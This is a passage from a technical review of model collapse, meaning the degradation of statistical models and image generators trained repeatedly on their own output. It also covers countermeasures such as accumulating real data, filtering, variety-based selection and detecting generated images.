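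The loss is worse for rare cases. If a coin truly lands heads 1% of the time and one outside flip is added per round, the model will give heads a share below 0.1% about 89% of the time.

Jangjoo and colleagues found that a prior, which favours some parameter values before any data arrive, can also prevent collapse, as can regularisation, which penalises extreme parameters. But the variety that survives then reflects the prior instead of real data, and an exponential prior did not prevent collapse in their Poisson example. They state that the effect of outside data depends on the model and on $q$, which is more cautious than the announcement's "in all cases". According to King's College London, the published study found similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network. Moore-Colyer reported in *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* that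 larger models are the next step.

### How fast the real share may shrink

Turgeman and Tirer (November 2026) asked when repeated estimation becomes fully accurate rather than just avoiding collapse. They studied a normal distribution in any number of dimensions, with data accumulating over the rounds. In round $t$, a batch of $n_t$ samples joins the pool and brings its size to $N_{t+1}$. A share $\alpha_t$ of the batch comes from the current model and the rest is real, but the estimates treat all samples alike, as happens when nobody can tell which web images are generated.

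They prove that the estimated mean and variance converge to the true ones if and only if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}}=\infty.$$

Each term is the fraction of the whole pool made up of newly added real samples. With batches of constant size, $n_t/N_{t+1}$ is roughly $1/t$. Any fixed real share, even 1%, then satisfies the condition, because the sum of $1/t$ grows without limit. The real share can also shrink towards zero if it does so as slowly as $1/\ln t$. If it shrinks as fast as $1/\sqrt t$, the sum is finite and some error always remains.

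One real sample per round is enough to meet the condition if the batches stay the same size, but not if they grow in proportion to the round number.

Convergence can be extremely slow. If the generated share is constant at $\alpha$, the squared error of the mean falls in proportion to

$$N^{-1}\ \text{for }\alpha<\tfrac12,\qquad N^{-1}\ln N\ \text{for }\alpha=\tfrac12,\qquad N^{-2(1-\alpha)}\ \text{for }\alpha>\tfrac12.$$

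Generated samples repeat the pool's existing error, and only real samples correct it. If $\alpha$ is the generated fraction of each batch and $N$ is the pool's size, an old error shrinks as $N^{-(1-\alpha)}$ and its square as $N^{-2(1-\alpha)}$. New random errors add about $1/N$ to the squared error. When more than half of each batch is generated, the old errors' contribution shrinks more slowly than $1/N$ and eventually makes up most of the squared error. Halving the squared error takes twice as much data when generated samples are a minority, 32 times as much when they are 90% of each batch, and about $10^{15}$ times as much when they are 99%.

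Their simulations started from 20 real samples and added 10 per round. When 90% of each batch was generated, the error at first rose by 25%. By the time the pool had a million samples, about 100,000 of them were real, yet the estimate of the mean was only about as accurate as one from 100 real samples. Removing the generated samples would therefore have increased the effective number of real samples about a thousandfold. When generated samples are a minority, the benefit of removing them stays limited however large the pool becomes. Turgeman and Tirer also trained a small diffusion model repeatedly on CIFAR-10, and the results broadly followed the same pattern.

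### What carries over to large networks

The ranking of the three schemes does seem to carry over. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, and the loss on real data rose under replacement but not under accumulation. They consider collapse unlikely in practice, because old data remain on the internet, new real data keep arriving, and developers filter what they collect. Any model trained on finite samples also risks losing rare cases, but a neural network may give some probability to images it has never seen, so a missing kind of image can reappear.

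The exact rates and limits do not apply to large networks. They depend on the models being simple enough to solve, and Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large networks, which have far more parameters, operate under very different conditions.

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, come closer to a general result. They study maximum likelihood for any family of distributions that changes smoothly with its parameters, under accumulation with $n$ new samples per round and no new real data. If $n$ is large enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error of the $d$ parameters after $T$ rounds is at most

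$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(4d/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The bound does not depend on $T$, and the required $n$ grows only with powers of $\log T$. Barzilai and Shamir believe that neural networks mostly meet their assumptions, at least approximately. One assumption is doubtful because it requires every small change to the parameters to have a noticeable effect on the distribution, and in large networks many changes to the weights have almost none.

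Barzilai and Shamir also show that accumulation can fail without smoothness. In their example, which they call artificial, the real data lie evenly between 0 and 1, but the model can also put a little probability between 2 and 3, part of it in an extremely narrow spike. The first model fits almost perfectly, but about one time in five, the batch it generates contains a stray value between 2 and 3. The second model then places the spike exactly on that value, because this makes the training data vastly more probable under the model. It gives the spike far too much weight, even though all the real data are still in the training set.

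Systematic error is a more practical concern. Most of these theorems exclude it by assuming that the model can represent the real data and that training finds the best fit. Suppose again that a generator's output always has the correct mean but 5% less variance than its training data. After 100 rounds of replacement, 0.6% of the variance remains. With accumulation and equal batches, the pool still has about 81%, but the variance keeps falling because a systematic error enters the pool in proportion to $1/t$, not $1/t^2$, and the sum of $1/t$ grows without bound. Adding new real data stops the fall but does not fully restore the variance. The pool eventually settles at 95% of the true variance if 50% of each new batch is real, at 69% if 10% is real, and at 17% if 1% is real.

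Papers also use "collapse" to mean different things, so some results look more contradictory than they are. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean test error that grows without limit, and they list three other uses in the literature: output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and artefacts that grow stronger each round. *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) uses the term for a regression model that stops improving as its training set grows, which can happen with as little as one generated example per thousand. A model can collapse by that definition in a single round, even if its error never rises.

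## Repeated training of image generators

Repeated training on generated images damages image generators much as it damages the simple models above, but also in ways that a mean and a variance do not show. The damage depends mainly on how many real images each round includes and on how people sample or select the generated images for the next round.

### Losing quality or losing variety

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early experiments, reported in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. They trained StyleGAN2 on 70,000 photographs of faces from the FFHQ dataset and a diffusion model on MNIST digits. In each later round, they trained a new generator from scratch on images from earlier generators, used alone, with the original real images, or with new real images.

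When trained only on generated images, with no guidance, both generators got worse within five rounds. FID rose, while precision and recall fell. The faces developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger every round, possibly because of the generator's architecture. By the tenth round, the digits were illegible.

With guidance, the digits lost variety more than quality. At a guidance scale of 2, their precision rose, but their recall fell faster than without guidance, and FID still got worse. Even at a scale of 1.25, the digits stayed legible for ten rounds, but by the end there was little more than one version of each.

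Guidance keeps images close to typical ones, so they drift less. But the next generator learns the narrowed range as if it were the full range, and guidance then narrows it again. In the version with a normal distribution, a guidance scale of 1.25 corresponds to keeping 80% of the variance each round, so only 11% is left after ten rounds, even with unlimited samples.

Over about six rounds, keeping all 70,000 photographs in the training set slowed the damage to the faces but did not stop it. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline. Six rounds are too few to show this, because a decline that levels off later would look the same at that stage. The theorems on accumulation predict that the decline does level off in simple models. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) accepts that fixed real data or accumulation can limit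 the damage, but not that either can make later generators better than the first.

New real images worked better. In one experiment, each round of training used 2,000 new real images of digits and 2,000 generated ones. FID settled at the same level whether the first generator had been trained on 2,000 or 3,000 real images.

In simulations with normal distributions, a modest number of generated samples could even help, because they carried information from real data used in earlier rounds. With guidance, generated samples did harm above a certain number. That limit did not keep growing with the number of fresh real samples, and it was lower when guidance was stronger.

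### From new images to copies

A generator can also fail by copying its training images. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, measured this with a generalisation score, the average distance from each generated image to the nearest training image:

$$\text{GS}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G}\min_{z\in D}\kappa(x,z).$$

Here $G$ is the set of generated images, $D$ is the training set and $\kappa$ is the distance between two images. A score near zero means the generator is reproducing its training set.

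The experiments started with between 1,024 and 32,768 CIFAR-10 photographs. In each round, a new diffusion model was trained from scratch on the previous model's images, with the training set kept the same size. With 32,768 images, the early generators made new pictures, but after several rounds the later ones made only near-copies of their training images. With 1,024 images, the generator was already copying in the first round. The score fell almost exponentially, and more slowly for larger sets.

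Earlier research had found that diffusion models memorise small datasets and generalise from large ones. Here the dataset stayed the same size, but its images moved closer together into many tight clusters, while their overall spread stayed about the same. For example, the six positions 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 have a variance of 11.7, and each is 2 away from its nearest neighbour. The positions 1, 1.1, 4.95, 5.05, 8.9 and 9 have a similar variance of 10.4, but each is only 0.1 away from its nearest neighbour.

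A set of near-duplicates contains less information than its size suggests, so the next generator can memorise it more easily. Shi and colleagues estimated the entropy of each training set (not of a classifier's predictions) from its nearest-neighbour distances. This entropy had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the generalisation score, though part of that may arise because both measures use nearest-neighbour distances. The experiments do not show why the entropy falls.

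The score fell under accumulation too. The researchers ran fewer than ten rounds, so they could not tell whether it would reach zero or level off above zero.

### How fresh images dilute old errors

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, worked out how long an error survives when every round includes fresh real images. Let $p$ be the real distribution and $\hat p_i$ the generator's distribution in round $i$. The next generator trains on the mixture

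$$q_i=\alpha p+(1-\alpha)\hat p_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is the fresh share. They measure the generator's distance from the real data by

$$D_i=\mathbb E_p\!\left[\left(\frac{\hat p_i(x)}{p(x)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

Mixing multiplies every deviation $\hat p_i/p-1$ by $1-\alpha$, and therefore multiplies $D_i$ by $(1-\alpha)^2$. If 10% of real images but only 5% of generated ones show a rare animal, $D_i$ is 0.028. When half the images in the mixture are fresh, 7.5% show the animal and $D_i$ falls to 0.007, a quarter of its previous value.

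Training on the mixture adds a new error $\varepsilon_i^2$, which comes from imperfect noise prediction. Not all of it reaches the finished images, because some errors cancel during denoising. On CIFAR-10, an estimated 30% or so remained visible. Over $N$ rounds, the errors combine roughly as

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}(1-\alpha)^{2(N-1-k)}\varepsilon_k^2.$$

The table shows what these weights mean. Its last column gives the eventual total error as a multiple of the error from one round, assuming that every round adds the same amount.

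| Fresh share $\alpha$ | Weight of an error after three more rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.0001% | 1.01 |

The theorem is weaker than the formula suggests. It requires the errors to be small and to shrink quickly enough that their sum over all rounds is finite. It also adds a constant to $D_N$ that is at least as large as the largest distance in any round. The formula therefore describes how fast old errors fade but does not give the size of the total. A separate result shows that if the errors do not shrink, the distance from the real data cannot vanish.

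The stable case at $\alpha=0.9$ comes from a simulation with five clusters of points in ten dimensions. Over 20 rounds, the clusters stayed intact at $\alpha=0.9$, spread out somewhat at 0.5 and dispersed badly at 0.1. Instead of a neural network, Khelifa and colleagues used kernel density estimation, which tends to spread data out on its own.

They also trained a diffusion model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing and accessories. Samples quickly lost sharpness and variety at $\alpha=0.1$ but kept both at 0.9. The paper presents a chart of how much each round's error contributed as confirmation of the theory, but according to its caption, they calculated the contributions with the formula's weights, so the fading pattern was bound to appear.

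Stability at $\alpha=0.9$ is also not very surprising, since nine tenths of each training set is new real data. The simulation does not show at which value of $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.9 the damage becomes negligible, and that value would probably differ for other data.

### Drift from stopping the sampler early

Even a perfectly trained diffusion model can drift. Noise prediction becomes unstable in the last moments of denoising, so programs usually stop slightly early, at a small time $t_0$ instead of zero. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, isolated the effect of this truncation by assuming that everything else is exact. An image $X$ from the training distribution then comes out as

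$$e^{-t_0/2}X+\sqrt{1-e^{-t_0}}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is random noise. With $t_0=0.02$, this is $0.990X+0.141Z$. After ten passes through successive generators it is $0.905X+0.426Z$.

Fresh images limit how many passes the data have been through. A share $\alpha$ of the generator's output comes from images that have passed through one generator, a share $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ from images that have passed through two, and so on. In the long run, the generator's distribution is

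$$p_\infty=\alpha\,p^{(1)}+\alpha(1-\alpha)\,p^{(2)}+\alpha(1-\alpha)^2\,p^{(3)}+\dots,$$

where $p^{(k)}$ is the real distribution after $k$ passes. The average number of passes is $1/\alpha$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the limit becomes pure noise.

Khelifa and colleagues describe this process as a low-pass filter on the probability distribution, not on the fine detail of individual images. Low-order components describe coarse properties of the distribution, such as its average, and high-order components describe finer ones, such as tails and separate clusters. Each pass multiplies a component of order $n$ by $r=e^{-nt_0/2}$. After many passes, the fraction of the component that remains approaches $\alpha r/(1-(1-\alpha)r)$. With $t_0=0.02$, this gives the following values.

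| Fresh share $\alpha$ | Average passes | Order 1 remaining | Order 10 remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 98.9% | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 98.0% | 82.6% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 90.9% | 48.7% |

Two kinds of image can merge in this way. Suppose one feature clusters around −1 for one kind and around 1 for the other, each with a standard deviation of 0.8. The two peaks merge into one after 16 passes. At $\alpha=0.1$, about 21% of the final distribution has been through that many passes, compared with 0.003% at $\alpha=0.5$.

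The proposed remedy is to stop later with each round, so that $t_0$ shrinks towards zero. In theory this eventually removes the build-up, but only if the noise prediction stays accurate at very small $t_0$, where accurate prediction is hardest. Many current samplers also include a final step meant to remove the leftover noise, so truncation may matter less in practice than in this idealised model.

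### Predicting the loss of a rare kind

Averages over a whole dataset can hide the loss of a rare kind of image, and detecting it by running many full chains of generators takes a lot of computation. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) instead estimates the risk of this loss from single rounds of training. In its main setting, each generator trains on 128 examples, some fresh and some from the previous generator. A chain fails if, after six rounds, the generator produces the most typical examples of the rare kind less than half as often as they occur in the real data.

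The first step is to train many separate generators for one round, on sets with different numbers of rare examples, and record how often each generator produces the rare kind. Random sampling then determines the number of rare examples in the next training set. For example, if 5% of real images and 2% of the current generator's images are rare, a set of 40 fresh real images and 88 generated ones will contain $40\times0.05+88\times0.02\approx3.8$ rare images on average, compared with 6.4 if all were real. The chance that none of the 40 fresh images is rare is 13%. Repeating this calculation for every possible count gives the probability of failure after six rounds.

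The risk predictions were good for nine of the ten types of generator that produce points in a plane, with average errors of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. The tenth, a standard version of DDIM, a fast way of sampling from diffusion models, had an average error of 16.4 points. This generator's response to the same kind of training set changed from round to round, so measurements from one round did not apply to later ones. A short trial over several rounds revealed this problem.

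On Fashion-MNIST, bags were the rare category. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to some of the generated data between rounds. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its reference level. The noise had pushed other items into the bag category and typical bags away from its centre, so counting bags alone would not have revealed the loss of typical ones.

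The number of images that cross a class boundary depends on how noise is spread across them, as well as on the total amount. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.9 to every example gives the same overall variance as adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.8 to a quarter of them. At a distance of 0.5 from the boundary, the first method moves 29% of examples across it and the second about 10%. At a distance of 3, the figures are 0.04% and 1.2%. Occasional large changes are therefore more likely than frequent small ones to move images into a distant class.

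Random losses are much more likely with a training set of 128 examples than with one of millions of images. The method is best suited to small, specialised collections, where a rare disease or defect may have only a few examples.

### Classifiers and contaminated datasets

These experiments show what happens to generators, but not how well classifiers trained on images from later rounds recognise photographs. Alemohammad and colleagues left that question to future research, and the studies by Shi, Khelifa, Zhang and their colleagues did not measure accuracy on real test images either.

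Single-round results suggest that classifier accuracy would fall over repeated rounds, but not necessarily in step with FID. Narrow variety already hurts classifiers after one round, and copies of training images add nothing new. The Fashion-MNIST experiment suggests that a class can also keep its share of the training set while losing its best examples. But a fault that all classes share, such as the cross-hatching on the faces, might do little harm to a classifier that can ignore it. Only testing classifiers on photographs after each round would show how accuracy changes.

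Dataset contamination is a related problem that needs only one round of training. In *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?*, Hataya, Bao and Arai simulated collections of photographs that contain generated images. They found that contamination harmed later models to a degree that depended on the task and the share of generated images. Contamination differs from deliberate mixed training because people who do not know which images are generated cannot give them less weight or leave them out.

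### Keeping real images

*Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several countermeasures over five rounds. The researchers first trained a diffusion model on a full real dataset, then fine-tuned it in each round, usually on 1,000 images. The table shows the results on MNIST and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces.

| Training images in each round | Result |
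|---|---|
| Latest generated images only | Clear decline |
| 70% generated, 30% newly added real | Slower decline |
| All images so far | Stable |
| Random 1,000 of all images so far | Stable |
| The 1,000 that a filter scores highest | Stable, with lower FID than random choice |
| Random choice, with generated images moved to the nearest cluster centre | Lower recall and higher FID |

Accumulation did better than adding 30% real images, although its average share of real images was about the same. With equal batches, the real share falls from a half to a sixth over five rounds, averaging 29%. Accumulation probably did better because many of its generated images came from early rounds, when the generator was still good. The test is mild because fine-tuning on 1,000 images leaves much of what the first model learned in place.

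Other theory gives stricter conditions. Bertrand and colleagues proved that repeated training with fixed real data can be stable if the first generator is accurate enough and the share of real data stays high. *When AI Eats Itself* (2024), a review, highlights this proof as a possible solution. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) studied diffusion models with a very simple network. After rounds of purely generated data, its error bounds require either sample numbers that grow with the fourth power of the number of rounds or a real share of roughly $(i-1)/i$ in the last of $i$ rounds. For ten rounds, that means increasing the number of samples by a factor of 10,000 or using about 90% real data in the last round.

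Theory suggests that collapse is reversible when training includes fresh real images. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes collapse as generally irreversible, which is true if no outside information enters. In the truncation model with fresh real images, every round multiplies the distance from the long-run distribution by at most $\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e^{-t_0/2}$, wherever the generator starts. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $t_0=0.02$, at most 3% of the distance remains after ten rounds.

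### Selecting images

Selecting which images to train on can add outside information without new photographs. Cai and colleagues filter images with a small classifier, trained once on real images using the first generator's internal features. The filter scores each image by the probability it assigns to the image's label and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. Images from later rounds tended to score lower, so the filter kept more real and early-round images than random choice did. The method needs labels for all the images but doesn't require knowing which ones are real.

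Confidence filters can remove unusual images along with bad ones. In this experiment, recall stayed about as high as with random selection, probably because the filter also kept more real images. If each round used only the latest generator's output, the filter would have no real images to keep.

Other kinds of selection preserve quality but reduce variety. Ferbach and colleagues modelled people who choose the images they like best from each round. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, the generator's distribution converges to one that maximises the average reward. Suppose half of all images are photographs in soft light and half are in harsh light, and people slightly prefer soft light, so it makes up 60% of the selected images. If each generator copies the proportions exactly and people keep choosing in the same way, soft light makes up 98% of the selected images after ten rounds, though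 every image may still be excellent. If 30% of each training set consists of fresh images, evenly divided between soft and harsh light, the share of soft light settles at about 69%.

Matching images to cluster centres had a similar effect in the comparison by Cai and colleagues. It corrected unrealistic images by making them more typical, so precision stayed moderate while recall fell.

Shi and colleagues selected for variety instead. Their greedy method starts with a random image and repeatedly adds the one whose DINOv2 features are farthest from those of the images already selected. In one accumulation experiment, FID after eight rounds was 44.7 with this method and 75.7 with random selection. Much of the benefit probably came from selecting more real images, which lay outside the tight clusters of generated ones. On FFHQ, 65% of the selected images were real by the eighth round, compared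 with 12.5% under random selection.

The method also slowed the damage when there were no real images to find, but discarding too many images cancelled the benefit. In one test, the researchers generated twice as many images as usual and trained on the most varied subset.

| Share of generated images kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 56.0 | 44.7 | 40.0 | 38.2 | 49.5 |

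Selecting for variety can partly restore the variety lost through guidance. After eight rounds on MNIST with accumulation, FID was 74.4 without guidance, 66.2 with guidance, and 22.4 with guidance and selection. Selection prevented the digits from becoming identical while guidance kept them clear. However, the greedy selection method is slow and can favour badly distorted images, because they are also far from all the others.

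### Detecting generated images

If developers could tell which images are generated, they could remove them or limit their share of the training data. Some detectors look for traces that generators leave in the pixels. Others look for a watermark, a hidden signal that the generator's developer adds.

If 20% of a collection is generated, and a detector removes 90% of the generated images but also 5% of the photographs, the generated share falls to 2.6%. However, the detector may tend to reject unusual photographs, such as heavily edited pictures or scenes in strange light, in which case filtering could remove the rare cases it was meant to protect.

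Watermarks can identify generated images only if the generator's developer uses them and the signal survives editing. Alemohammad and colleagues also warn that a watermark is itself an artefact. If marked images get past the filter, later generators might learn the mark and amplify it, as they amplified the cross-hatching. Removing every generated image is not always best, since a modest number can help when real images are scarce.

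### How likely collapse is in practice

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper, *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, that prominent collapse scenarios rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as developers discarding all their photographs after each round or training only on unfiltered output from their latest generator. They also pointed out that some forms of collapse, such as the loss of all variance, take so many rounds that they are rarely a practical concern.

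Shi and colleagues agree that variance disappears slowly, but reply that the quality and variety of images decline much sooner. Their experiments support this for small generators and images 32 pixels wide. However, their clearest results come from replacing all the data in every round, an assumption the position paper criticises. The results on rare kinds of image are harder to dismiss because real images entered every round, though the training sets were tiny.

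It is still unclear how many generated images reach training sets. Alemohammad and colleagues found pictures from several older generators, including StyleGAN and DALL-E, in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. This shows that generated images do reach training sets, but not how often. Their statement that generated data would soon far outnumber real data on the internet was a forecast. Surveys of generated text on web pages do not measure this either, because a page with a generated article may still show ordinary photographs.

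Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that most newer generators produce less varied training sets than Stable Diffusion 1.5 when the prompt is only a class name. This loss of variety doesn't prove collapse. Recirculated images could have contributed, but so could tuning for attractive pictures and training on long captions. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train the same generator on two copies of a web collection, one with the generated images removed, and compare how well the two resulting models cover rare kinds of photograph.
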